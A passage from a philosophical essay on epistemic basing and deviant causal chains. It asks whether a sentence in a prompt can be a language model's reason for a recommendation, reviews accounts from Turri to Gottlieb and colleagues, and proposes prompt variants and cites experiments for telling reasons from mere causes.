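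Which causes count as direct in a neural network depends largely on the choice of variables. If the variables are the sentences of the prompt and the recommendation, the audit sentence is a direct cause on all four routes. If they include the complete state of the network after each layer, only the last of these states is a direct cause. But in the usual design, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers instead of replacing the list. If we treat these additions as the variables, even an early layer's addition can be a direct cause, because it is still in the list at the end, and the same computation can have dozens of direct causes instead of one.

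A more useful set would include a judgement that B's vials are unsafe and a level of general caution. The direct cause of the recommendation would then be the judgement on the uptake route and the caution on the caution route. This sorts the two routes correctly, but directness contributes little to that result, because an experimenter would already have decided that a recommendation may rest on a judgement about B and not on a state of caution.

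Direct causes can be deviant too. In one of Turri's examples, Wilt believes that the lettuce has wilted, and a random fault in his brain makes this belief directly cause him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. The first belief is clearly not his reason for the second.

### Habits of thought

Turri's own solution starts from how fragile things can behave. A baby knocks a glass off a table, and it breaks. A dinner guest knocks a carafe off a table, and someone catches it because they know glass is fragile. Both outcomes occur because glass is fragile, but only the breaking manifests its fragility. Turri doesn't define "manifest" because he thinks we understand it well enough from such cases.

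He proposes that you believe something for a reason if and only if the reason's causing your belief manifests at least one of your cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or keeping beliefs, or similar attitudes, in certain circumstances, such as trusting what people say or taking experience at face value. Habitual fallacies count too, so you can also believe something for a bad reason.

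When you feel pain and believe that your leg hurts, your belief manifests a trait of this kind. But the whole connection from seeing Sylvia to believing that your leg hurts doesn't manifest one, because you aren't disposed to treat her presence as a sign of pain. Wilt's belief about the Patriots doesn't manifest one either, because it comes from a random fault, not a habit.

In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye replies with a deviant chain that is habitual. Joe always runs when he believes he is late for class, and whenever he runs, he believes he is running. He is therefore disposed to believe he is running whenever he believes he is late. Yet his being late is not his reason for believing he is running. Turri might answer that this disposition isn't cognitive, because it depends on Joe physically running. Ye thinks this would exclude too much, since ordinary reasoning also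 involves purely physical events in the brain. That objection seems hasty, because events in the brain are how Joe thinks, and running isn't part of his thinking. But Turri's answer wouldn't help with a language model, because everything between prompt and answer happens inside the network.

A model's aversion to the word "contamination" seems to fit Turri's definition of a cognitive trait, if a recommendation can count as an attitude. The aversion is a stable disposition to reach a certain verdict in certain circumstances, and it comes from training, not from a random fault like Wilt's. Turri can't exclude it for being unreliable, because he counts habitual fallacies as cognitive traits. Jewell considers restricting cognitive traits to dispositions that normally yield knowledge, but then nobody could believe anything purely for bad reasons.

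A better restriction would limit cognitive traits by what triggers them. When people trust testimony, they respond to the content of what someone has told them. Counting only responses to content as cognitive traits would exclude the word and position routes, which bypass the content of the audit sentence, but not the caution route, which depends on it.

A response to content can also be a mere association. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks he is having so much fun, goes on to think there is so much suffering in the world. He responds to the content of his first thought but doesn't infer the second from it. The caution route could likewise be an association that leads from any bad news to a preference for the status quo.

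Turri also sketches a more general account, which covers systems without beliefs. A system produces a result non-deviantly if producing it manifests features that enable the system to produce results of that type in normal conditions. If a coffee machine catches fire and the heat happens to produce a perfect pot of coffee, we don't credit the machine with making it, because its coffee-making features were not responsible.

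To apply this to a model, we have to choose the type of result. If the type is any recommendation, the word route is not deviant, because the association with "contamination" is one of the features that normally help the model produce recommendations. If the type is a recommendation that fits the evidence, the word route still isn't clearly deviant, because sentences that contain the word usually do report contamination, and so the association will often lead to the right supplier.

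### Causing a belief by making it rational

Wedgwood (2006), in *The normative force of reasoning*, builds support into the causal condition. As Jewell sets out his account, each step of reasoning requires the earlier thoughts to cause the conclusion directly, and to do so because they make it rational. This means that the causing must manifest a general disposition to believe propositions, across a wide range of them, in response to thoughts that make believing them rational. Seeing Sylvia doesn't make it rational to believe that your leg hurts, so that belief fails the condition. Long arguments are less of a problem for Wedgwood than for McCain, because they can consist of many such steps.

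Wedgwood's condition separates the uptake route from the word, position and caution routes, none of which reliably follows what the evidence makes rational. It resembles the sensitivity that some philosophers require of actions, but the response must follow rational support instead of the agent's intentions.

But people also believe things for bad reasons. Someone may believe she will win a lottery because she dreamed of winning. The dream is her reason, though it doesn't make her belief rational. Wedgwood acknowledges that his account covers only rational reasoning. This restriction limits it as a general theory, but matters less for deviant cases like the clinic's, in which the premise does support the answer.

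Jewell's main objection is that a malfunction could produce the right disposition. In the example, Carlos has a disease that stops him from using modus ponens, the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p, then q", but he otherwise reasons normally. A lucky brain lesion then makes him draw the conclusions that he would have drawn by modus ponens. His beliefs fit his evidence again, but Jewell denies that this evidence is his reason for holding them.

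Wedgwood had considered a similar case, in which a neuroscientist implants a narrow compulsion in someone's mind. He thought acting on it would not be reasoning, because reasoning exercises a more general ability. Jewell replies that Wedgwood mentions only a general disposition in his definition, and that Carlos still has one, although part of it now depends on the lesion.

It is not obvious whether Carlos can reason. If the lesion went on working reliably, it would be much like an implant that restored a lost ability, and many people would say that he could reason again. But for language models, a general disposition made up of separate parts is a serious possibility. A model might have thousands of narrow associations, each triggered by certain words and products, that together nearly always lead it to recommend the supplier that the evidence supports. It would have a general disposition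 of the kind Wedgwood describes, although each recommendation came from one crude association. To exclude this case, his account would have to require the general disposition to explain the particular recommendation.

### Taking the premise to support the answer

Ye thinks causal accounts should look for deviance in why the causal chain runs, rather than in how it runs, as they have done. On Ye's account, a belief rests on a reason if and only if the reason causes the belief, and the person's believing that the reason supports the belief causes the reason to have this effect. Ye explains this with Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Clicking a mouse triggers a movement of the cursor, while the engineers' work in building the computer is a structuring cause, which explains why clicking can have that effect. Similarly, a belief about support can make it possible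 for a reason to produce a further belief. Your belief that your leg hurts doesn't rest on seeing Sylvia, because you don't believe that seeing her supports it.

Ye rejects a simpler account on which it is enough that the reason and the belief about support together cause the new belief. Suppose someone thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the conclusion that she is perspiring. These thoughts excite her, and the excitement makes her perspire. She then believes that she is perspiring, but the room's heat is not her reason for believing it.

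A small change to the example creates a problem for Ye's own account. Suppose the person in the example dreads perspiring, and the thought of the heat alarms her only because she believes that heat makes perspiring likely. The alarm then makes her perspire. The case meets Ye's conditions, yet her reason for believing that she is perspiring is that she can feel it.

In the supplier example, the weights are structuring causes on all four routes, since they determine what effect the audit sentence can have. They are like the engineers' work on the computer, which needs no belief about cursors. Ye's account would require the network to represent the audit as supporting A, and this representation to explain why the sentence changes the recommendation. A citation that the model writes after recommending A comes too late to explain that change.

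Boghossian defends a similar requirement for inference, called the taking condition. A thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion partly because of this. Otherwise, he argues, one thought merely follows another, as in the depressive's case.

This condition faces an infinite-regress objection drawn from Lewis Carroll. Suppose a pharmacist accepts that B's vials are contaminated, and that if they are, the clinic should not buy them. To conclude that the clinic should not buy them, she must take these premises to support that conclusion. If taking them to support it means accepting a third premise, that the conclusion is true if the first two are, then she must also take all three premises to support it. That would require a fourth premise, and so on, so she would never reach the conclusion.

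Boghossian discusses two forms of the problem. The first is how a thinker comes to take the premises to support the conclusion. If she had to infer this, the inference would require another taking, and so on. He answers that some takings come from intuition, as when it strikes someone that a conclusion follows. The second is how the taking then leads to the conclusion. He compares this to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left. The intention guides his stroke without further inference. Ye stops the regress in a similar way, with basic beliefs about support that need no further reasons, such as the belief that modus ponens is correct.

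Wright (2012) instead recommends dropping the taking condition, partly based on a comparison between inference and rational action. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* argues that someone can infer a conclusion without representing that the premises support it. The person may have to treat the premises as supporting the conclusion, but only in the trivial sense of inferring it from them.

The condition may also be too demanding for children. In an example of Boghossian's, Jack is playing hide and seek and sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree. He reasons that she wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so she must be behind another. Jack may be too young to have any thought about premises supporting conclusions. Boghossian still counts this as inference, and he holds that in quick, automatic reasoning generally, the taking can be tacit.

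Ye likewise says that a child doesn't need the concept of evidence, and that an unspoken awareness that one thing makes another likely can be enough. If a two-year-old lacks even that awareness, her belief that there is a tree may not be properly based on seeing it, any more than Joe's belief that he is running is properly based on his being late. This is hard to accept, since seeing a tree is about as good a basis as a belief can have.

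Boghossian does exclude animals. The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing so for an animal it has learned is harmless. Hilary Kornblith calls this reasoning, because the bird combines what it perceives with stored information. Boghossian disagrees because he thinks inference must be under the thinker's control, so that we can hold the thinker responsible for it. He excludes machines on similar grounds.

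Allowing the taking to be tacit makes the condition easier to meet but harder to test. If a model can take the audit to support A without representing this explicitly, the evidence that it does so will presumably be that, across many cases, it responds to what supports a recommendation. The same evidence would show that the model has the disposition Wedgwood describes.

### When the brain breaks down

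Jewell argues that neurological breakdowns provide counterexamples to all such causal repairs. In one case, Margo has a brain lesion that makes her belief that her coffee is bitter directly cause and sustain a belief that Vincent Gallo loves shellfish, but the first belief is not her reason for the second. Jewell notes that McCain seems willing to accept cases like this as basing. In another, Ann has a lasting malfunction that compels her to believe that people are her friends whenever she believes something bad about them. Her beliefs follow a stable disposition, but Jewell denies that people's faults are her reasons for thinking them friends.

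Requiring the person to believe that the premise supports the conclusion doesn't solve the problem. In one example, John believes that Anna is rude, and that her rudeness makes it likely that she is his friend. A lesion makes these two beliefs cause him to believe that she is his friend, without any reasoning on his part. Jewell concludes that a malfunction can always bring together the elements that a causal theory requires.

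Jewell proposes excluding such cases by treating believing for a reason as the exercise of a capacity whose function is to be sensitive to normative reasons. Any regular pattern of behaviour can reveal a disposition, even a disposition to malfunction, but a capacity has an aim and so can work well or badly. John's lesion bypasses this capacity, so his belief doesn't rest on Anna's rudeness, even though he has the relevant belief about support.

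A breakdown is harder to define for a language model. The word, position and caution routes could all be normal products of training. If the network's function is to predict text, an association between "contamination" and warnings may serve that function well.

Jewell considers a similar objection about people, that their cognitive capacities really aim at survival or reproduction, and replies in part that one capacity can have both a biological and a cognitive function. A model trained first to predict text and then to give sound advice might likewise have two functions. The caution route could then be a failure at giving advice, even if the model had predicted text correctly.

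## Can a sentence in a prompt be a language model's reason at all?

The climber's loss of grip is deviant because he could have let go for the same reason that unnerved him. A rope snapping under the weight of two men isn't deviant, because ropes never act for reasons. If language models are like ropes in this respect, the audit causes the recommendation on all four routes, including the uptake route, without being the model's reason for it.

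### Inference and association

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) defend a view with this consequence in *How LLMs Might Think*. They leave open whether language models think at all, but claim that if models do think, they probably do so only by association and never by inference.

When people infer, they typically move from one belief to a second belief that the first supports, such as from believing that it rained last night to believing that the ground is wet. In an association, one thought just activates another, as thinking of Paris may bring France to mind. The word "unscrupulous" might make you think of lawyers without making you judge that lawyers are unscrupulous.

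To distinguish associations from inferences, Gottlieb and colleagues look at what can break the connection. If you eat lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomit, the smell will make you feel sick from then on. It will do so even if you learn that somebody had poisoned that portion, which is an excellent reason not to blame the fish. On their account, only extinction and counterconditioning weaken an association directly. In extinction, the first thing keeps occurring without the second, as when a bell rings repeatedly without food and a dog stops salivating at the sound. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to something, as when a dog that likes leaving the yard gets a shock each time it tries. Inferences also respond to reasons. If you infer from the wet ground that it rained, you will think again when you hear that a sprinkler was on.

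Their argument has two premises. The first is that if extinction and counterconditioning are the only direct ways to change a transition between thoughts, that transition is probably associative. The second is that they are the only direct ways to change the transitions in a language model. The premises are restricted to direct ways because brain damage can disrupt any transition, whether or not it is associative.

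### Four ways to change a model

Gottlieb and colleagues support the second premise by considering four ways of changing what a model does. The simplest is more training on text. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would always continue "sleep" with "furiously". If engineers then trained it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it would stop doing so. They classify this as extinction. Engineers can also fine-tune a model by scoring its responses. A model that gets low scores for telling users that their questions are stupid will stop telling them so, which they classify as counterconditioning. A third way is to change the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token. They consider this indirect, like wiring electrodes to your brain that make you think of food whenever you do sums.

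The fourth is to chat with the model, which they admit is the hardest to classify. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. They grant that this looks like learning but not much like associative learning, especially if the model is applying a rule.

They nevertheless deny that a prompt can change a model's thinking by giving it reasons. To do that, the prompt would have to supply a motivating reason, and nobody can act on a consideration without believing it. They hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights. Since the weights stay fixed during a conversation, nothing in a prompt can become a belief, or therefore a motivating reason. The audit could still be an excellent normative reason to recommend supplier A, but not the model's reason for doing so.

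According to Susanna Siegel, we can assess attention as rational or irrational only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. For example, a recruiter might look only at certain parts of a CV because of something they inferred from a prejudice. Gottlieb and colleagues use this idea to answer the objection that a prompt at least directs the network's attention, which can be rational or irrational. We would need to know whether models infer before we could use their attention as evidence that they do.

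Their classification of training is open to question. They distinguish a mental process from the machinery that implements it, because otherwise every neural network would count as associative by definition. It seems just as important to distinguish a process from the training that produced it. A child can learn long division from hundreds of worksheets marked with ticks and crosses, and end up following a rule. Something similar can happen in a network. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a network on addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. At first the network memorised the examples. After many more small corrections, it came to map the numbers onto a circle and add them there, a general method that also worked for sums it had never seen.

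### Do beliefs have to be in the weights?

Gottlieb and colleagues cite Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for the claim that beliefs are in the weights. But Chalmers says this only of dispositional beliefs, such as your belief that Paris is the capital of France, which you hold even when you are asleep. An occurrent judgement is one you are actively making, for example that France has won more medals than Australia. A network would encode such a judgement in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes a text, which change with every prompt.

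People often act on thoughts that they hold only briefly. If a pharmacist hears that the left-hand fridge is broken and puts a delivery in the right-hand one, the broken fridge is her reason even if she has forgotten about it by evening. Even someone who could no longer form lasting memories might read that a bottle contains poison and pour it away for that reason. If Gottlieb and colleagues refused to call such short-lived thoughts beliefs, they would have to accept that people can act for reasons without beliefs in that sense. Their own definition of a thought includes occurrent judgements as well as standing beliefs.

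Goldstein and Levinstein use the same distinction to answer an argument based on the work of Grace Helton, who holds that a mental state is a belief only if the person who has it could revise it in the face of strong evidence. A model's occurrent states can be revised during a conversation, even though its weights can't.

They also describe an experiment in which a temporary state plays part of the role of a belief. Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A second program could use the network's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change what was on a square, the network predicted moves that fit the altered board. The position differs from game to game, so the network can't have stored it in its weights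 and has to work it out from the moves so far.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found signs of temporary beliefs in what models say. In one task, a model reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which all the players have hidden roles, and judges whether a given player is the werewolf. They had two models reason about each case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning it had just written. The weights were the same throughout, so if these probabilities expressed beliefs, the beliefs did not depend on the weights alone.

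The clinic gets its advice from a running copy of the model that has processed the prompt, since a file of weights on a disk doesn't recommend anything. The news of the audit can be part of that copy's temporary state. This is a reply to a defender of Gottlieb and colleagues who might say that the thinker is the model itself, and that only a running copy of it changes during a conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues mostly write about the model rather than its copies, and hope that the choice makes no difference.

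Their case against prompts depends on the claim about where beliefs are stored. Without it, they might still object that a prompt only gives the model new material and leaves its transitions unchanged, but reasons usually work on people in this way too. If the pharmacist learns that the auditors mixed up their samples, she will stop distrusting B but will be as ready as ever to avoid contaminated drugs. If her change of mind is a response to a reason, a prompt shouldn't have to change a model's weights to give it one. Their case therefore fails if a temporary state can function as a belief. This doesn't prove that models infer, because a temporary state could still lead to an answer by mere association.

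### Do models' temporary states behave like beliefs?

Believing something takes more than representing it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. Interpretationists, such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain sufficiently complex behaviour. Representationalists require internal states that represent the world and also help produce behaviour in the right way.

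Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. Programming agents that divide a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans seem to have both. But these agents get their goals from a user's instructions and usually start each session afresh. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious difficulty is that a small change of wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. One possible answer is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and aims.

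Smolin and Wilder tested how consistent models are within a single case. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: Werewolf, screening patients for kidney disease, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions that all depended on the same unknown fact, such as whether the patient had the disease. Three asked how likely it was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Smolin and Wilder then supposed that one number z, between 0 and 1, captured the model's degree of belief about the case, and that its chance p of answering yes to decision j followed

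log( p / (1 − p) ) = α + β · log( z / (1 − z) )

The numbers α and β are fixed for each decision, and β is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. The value of z was estimated from a model's answers to some of the questions and used to predict its answers to the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable and were also more easily swayed by how a decision was framed, for example as a bet or as a choice between two kinds of error.

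Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that systems built to predict the next word are bound to give incoherent probabilities, so a bookmaker could always sell them a set of bets that loses money overall. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's result, because their method allows for noise and people have beliefs without being perfectly coherent.

Their experiment can't show why a model has a given degree of belief. If the word "contamination" lowered a model's estimate of B's safety by mere association, the lower estimate could still show up consistently in all its answers. Similarly, Lehrer's lawyer could have given consistent answers about his client's innocence based on his cards.

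### Mathematical proofs as evidence of inference

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) hold that models generate text from learned associations and only appear to infer. On their account, a model asked who first walked on the Moon gives the most likely continuation of the words, and a model that writes out a chain of reasoning is imitating the arguments in its training text.

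Proofs of unfamiliar problems are hard to explain in this way. In an early example, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built around a language model, solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The problems were new, so the system could not simply have recalled their solutions. Producing steps that sounded right would not have been enough either, because Lean rejects invalid ones.

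A valid proof doesn't show how AlphaProof found it. A program that guessed at random while Lean rejected its mistakes could in principle find one too, but there are far too many ways to go wrong in a long proof for this to be realistic. Something must have steered AlphaProof towards useful steps, and this steering looks a lot like inference.

Gottlieb and colleagues have a general reply to arguments that use what models can do as evidence that they make inferences. When you see a chair, part of your visual system infers what is in front of you from ambiguous signals, but you don't infer anything yourself. In the same way, they argue, a model might have a capacity that involves inference without itself making any inferences.

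The comparison with vision doesn't fit written proofs very well. A model that writes out a proof can list its steps and go back to correct one, because each line becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. You can't do either with the steps your visual system takes. And if some part of a network does infer from the audit that B's vials are unsafe, and this determines the recommendation, the clinic has little reason to care whether the inference can be attributed to the whole network.

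Proofs don't show how a model uses the audit. A mathematician who proves theorems can still choose a supplier on a hunch, and a model that can infer may still recommend A because of a word. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) describes work by Gurnee and colleagues suggesting that the same model can do both. They found that advanced models track routine associations locally but pass complex, multi-step problems through a shared internal workspace. If so, we need to ask whether a model responded to reasons in each answer, as well as whether it can do so in general.

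### Irrationality, basing and sampling

Other sceptics appeal to rationality rather than frozen weights. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that thinkers are by nature rational, but that ChatGPT, if it thinks, is not rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that ChatGPT doesn't think. As Gottlieb and colleagues explain, the charge of irrationality depends on what ChatGPT's beliefs would be about. Stoljar and Zhang think its premises would always concern statistical patterns of words, which don't support conclusions about the world. In the supplier example, the model would be drawing a conclusion about vials from facts about the word "contamination".

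Gottlieb and colleagues reply that bad inferences are still inferences. A maths teacher who marks a student's inference as incorrect still counts it as an inference. In the same way, a model that always reasoned badly would still be a thinker, though a bad one, so they reject the premise that thinkers must be rational. The other premise is also doubtful, because the network trained on Othello received only lists of moves, yet its activations represented the board and not just the sequence of symbols.

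Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues from two tasks that models' outputs lack a proper basing relation. In the first, a model tried to make computer programs run faster. Its changes often worked, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements, 31 percentage points below its success rate. In one case, it expected a change to speed up a program by reducing delays in fetching data from memory, but the program got faster by some other means. In the second task, the model adjusted the settings used to train another network. There, 90% of its explanations matched the measurements, but only 60% of its changes helped.

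These results are consistent with the model having based its actions on its explanations. People can act on a false belief, as Othello did, and a doctor can choose a treatment because of a correct diagnosis and still see the treatment fail. To show that the model didn't act on its explanations, Chacón Sartori would need evidence that it would have made the same changes whatever it took the problem to be.

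Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) is mainly about moral responsibility. In Keshet's view, responsible agents must have thoughts that mean something to them and be able to treat their actions as their own. A thermometer that gives the wrong temperature is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading has meaning only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's output, and that drawing tokens at random doesn't give the model a choice. Even a model that writes several solutions and picks the most common one does not recognise them as competing reasons.

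Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice. But the draw comes after the network has assigned its probabilities, and the puzzle about the audit is why the sentence made A so probable. That puzzle would remain if the program always took the most probable token. Recognising reasons as reasons is also a demanding standard, close to Boghossian's taking condition. A small child's reason for putting on a coat can be that it is cold, long before anyone would hold the child morally responsible for much.

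### Inference as refined association

Whether models infer depends partly on what inference is. According to Gottlieb and colleagues' summary of Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's account, inference requires thoughts structured like sentences and a built-in rule that leads from one thought to the next because of that structure. One such rule leads from "x is F" and "if x is F, then x is G" to "x is G", whatever F and G stand for. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that networks like these models have only a limited ability to build and combine such structures. If that is correct, models may not infer in this sense.

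Cameron Buckner proposes a less demanding standard. He argues that inference is a refined form of association, with no sharp boundary between the two. His example is a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can kill a lion, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness who sees such a giraffe judges that the situation resembles earlier successful hunts, and attacks. Buckner counts this judgement of similarity as an inference, although she applies no formal rule.

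Gottlieb and colleagues accept that the boundary between association and inference may not be sharp, but think their argument works as long as extinction and counterconditioning are the only direct ways of changing a model. All the model's transitions would then be associative, but if Buckner is right that some associative transitions are inferences, the model could still make inferences.

His example also suggests that associations can differ in quality. The lioness responds to giraffes differently depending on the ground, because they are dangerous on firm ground and easy prey in deep sand. A model with an equally flexible association would treat contamination as a reason to avoid B only if B's vials were contaminated. The word route is cruder, like a lioness attacking every giraffe she saw near sand, even those on firm ground.

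### Reasons in a functional sense

Chalmers suggests a way to describe such differences without first deciding whether models have minds. A thermostat may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. Chalmers calls states like these generalised propositional attitudes.

Similarly, a premise is a system's reason for an output, in a functional sense, if it influences that output by uptake, which requires neither a mind nor moral responsibility. A thermostat might switch on the heating because the room is cold, or because a draught from a window is cooling its sensor while the room is warm. We can distinguish these cases, and see that only the second calls for a repair, without attributing thoughts to the thermostat.

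If Gottlieb and colleagues are right that no sentence in a prompt is ever a model's motivating reason, the recommendation of A would not be deviant in the full sense that the climber's loss of grip is, because a sentence in the prompt could only cause the recommendation, never be the model's reason for it. But some recommendations would still depend on how the audit bears on the choice, while others would depend only on a word, a position or a general caution.

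## Which changes to a prompt tell a reason from a mere cause?

If the audit is a model's reason for recommending supplier A, its influence should depend on how it bears on the choice. The influence should survive a complete rewording that preserves this bearing, but disappear when an edit removes the bearing, even if the sentence about the audit stays the same. The deletion test can't check either prediction, so the clinic has to rewrite the prompt.

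### Six variants of the supplier prompt

Take three invented models that all give the same result in a deletion test. Each recommends A with probability 0.90 when the audit sentence is present and 0.30 when it is absent. One tracks the audit's bearing, one reacts to the word "contamination", and one becomes cautious when it reads alarming news. The clinic runs each model many times on six variants of the prompt, and calculates how much of the sentence's original effect survives in each:

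retained effect = ( P(A | variant) − 0.30 ) / 0.60

The 0.60 is the original effect, 0.90 − 0.30. A retained effect of 1 means the model favours A as much with the variant as with the original prompt. At 0, the model answers as if the audit sentence were absent, and below 0 it favours B more than it would without that sentence. The table gives the invented probabilities of A, with the retained effect in brackets.

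| Variant | Does the audit still favour A? | Tracks bearing | Reacts to words | Becomes cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase without "contamination" | Yes | 0.88 (0.97) | 0.40 (0.17) | 0.88 (0.97) |
| Audit "found no contamination" | No | 0.25 (−0.08) | 0.84 (0.90) | 0.35 (0.08) |
| Undercutter: the audit tested another firm's vials | No | 0.35 (0.08) | 0.87 (0.95) | 0.80 (0.83) |
| Sentence moved | Yes | 0.89 (0.98) | 0.88 (0.97) | 0.89 (0.98) |
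| Vials wanted for training staff to spot contamination | No, it favours B | 0.15 (−0.25) | 0.88 (0.97) | 0.86 (0.93) |
| Contamination at an unrelated third firm | No | 0.32 (0.03) | 0.55 (0.42) | 0.75 (0.75) |

The paraphrase might say that auditors found bacteria in B's vials. Schlosser requires that a mental state cause an action in virtue of its content, and the paraphrase tests whether the premise meets the same requirement. The premise loses most of its effect on the word-reactor but keeps nearly all of it on the other two models. Moving the sentence tests the same requirement by checking whether the effect depends on the premise's position. All three models pass because none of them depends on position.

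"Found no contamination" keeps the word "contamination" but reverses the content, so it tests the sensitivity that Bishop and others require. The word-reactor still recommends A 84% of the time. The tracker recommends A slightly less often than at baseline, because a clean audit counts a little in B's favour. The cautious model's rate also falls back, because a clean result doesn't trigger its caution.

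If the clinic stopped there, the cautious model would look almost exactly like the tracker, because bad news makes its answers more cautious whatever the wording or position. Only the undercutter, the changed goal and the third firm distinguish the two.

The undercutter leaves the audit sentence in place and adds that the auditors had tested another firm's vials by mistake. B's vials might still be contaminated, but the audit no longer gives any reason to think so. Boghossian and Ye require a thinker to take the premise to support the conclusion, so a model that met this requirement should stop relying on the audit. The cautious model retains 83% of the effect because it is responding to the bad news rather than to what the news implies about B.

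Placing the contamination at an unrelated third firm tests McDonnell's condition, which the audit fails if news of contamination anywhere would have had the same effect. The cautious model still retains 75% in this variant. The word-reactor retains 42%, because the word no longer appears next to B's name.

Changing the goal tests whether the recommendation has a goal, as teleologists require, and whether it would change if the goal did, as with Paul's two gardeners. If the clinic wants vials to teach staff to spot contamination, B's vials are more useful. The tracker shifts towards B, while the cautious model still prefers A. This variant would also detect a cautious model that becomes less cautious when it reads that the audit was a mistake, because here the contamination is real.

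Changing the goal could also affect the recommendation even if the prompt doesn't mention the audit. For example, price might matter more for training than for treatment. So the clinic should also delete the audit sentence under the new goal and use that result as the baseline, which the table assumes is still 0.30. Because the undercutter adds a sentence, the clinic should also check that adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length has no effect.

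### Undercutting evidence

Most published experiments use only one or two such variants. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, distinguish three ways of attacking an argument. Undermining attacks a premise, for example by denying that there was an audit. Rebutting attacks the conclusion, for example with evidence that A's vials are even worse. Undercutting attacks the step from premise to conclusion, so an undercutting defeater removes the premise's support without showing that the conclusion is false. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) cites John Pollock's 1987 work for this idea and illustrates it with a sprinkler that might explain a wet lawn.

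A rebuttal is a weaker test than an undercutter of whether the audit was the reason. Evidence against A could make a model switch to B even if the word "contamination" still counted against B as much as before. An undercutter provides no evidence for B, so if a model returns to its baseline, the model has probably stopped relying on the audit.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on small open models. They added a hint to exam questions, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)", and ran Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B 500 times on each of 800 questions. They measured the change in the log-odds of the suggested option, log( p / (1 − p) ), where p is the option's probability. The dog's opinion raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average, which multiplies the odds by more than 7.

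When a professor said the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The letter X appears in hints both for and against it, so the models were not just repeating the letter. They did worse when the prompt removed a hint's support without reversing its content. Both models moved substantially towards the suggested option when the prompt said the source was right only 25% of the time, no better than guessing, and even when it gave the accuracy as 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift in log-odds by 5.89, but increased it by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

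A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by 0.44. That is at most about a fifth of the dog's effect, so the description removed most of the hint's influence, though an undercutter should remove all of it. Explicit warnings not to trust a quoted source also weakened its influence without eliminating it.

These models passed the negation test and partly failed the undercutting one, much like the cautious model in the table, but the cause is more likely a habit of following suggestions than caution. To show how training could produce such a habit, Guo and colleagues rewarded a tiny network equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. The network learned to follow both, though it followed the informative one more.

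The frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested were better at adjusting to a source's stated accuracy. Most also responded nearly as strongly when a user reported a lookup tool's result as when the tool returned it directly.

A model may also fail to apply an undercutter it could recognise. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave six models a claim backed by impossible statistics. All six criticised the claim when they reviewed it alone, but when it came with claims from other sources, the impossible statistics increased its influence nearly as much as valid ones did. The comparison is a little unfair, since asking for a statistical review invites criticism, but anyone relying on the statistics as evidence should still care whether they are possible.

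In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), a second model warned that some evidence might be intended to deceive. The warnings lowered the first model's belief in the claims that the evidence supported, by 11% on average when Qwen2.5-72B gave them. To show that the warnings worked as undercutters, one would also have to check that they didn't reduce the model's trust in sound evidence, because a warning that made the model doubt everything would be another case of general caution.

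Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested how new facts affect conclusions that a model has already drawn. They gave models general rules about made-up things with names like "Kitylu", so that memorised facts couldn't help. After each new fact, they asked whether a conclusion still held and whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. When a fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model correctly classified the fact as weakening it 95.4% of the time, but correctly answered that the conclusion no longer held only 20.3% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the second figure was 3.5%.

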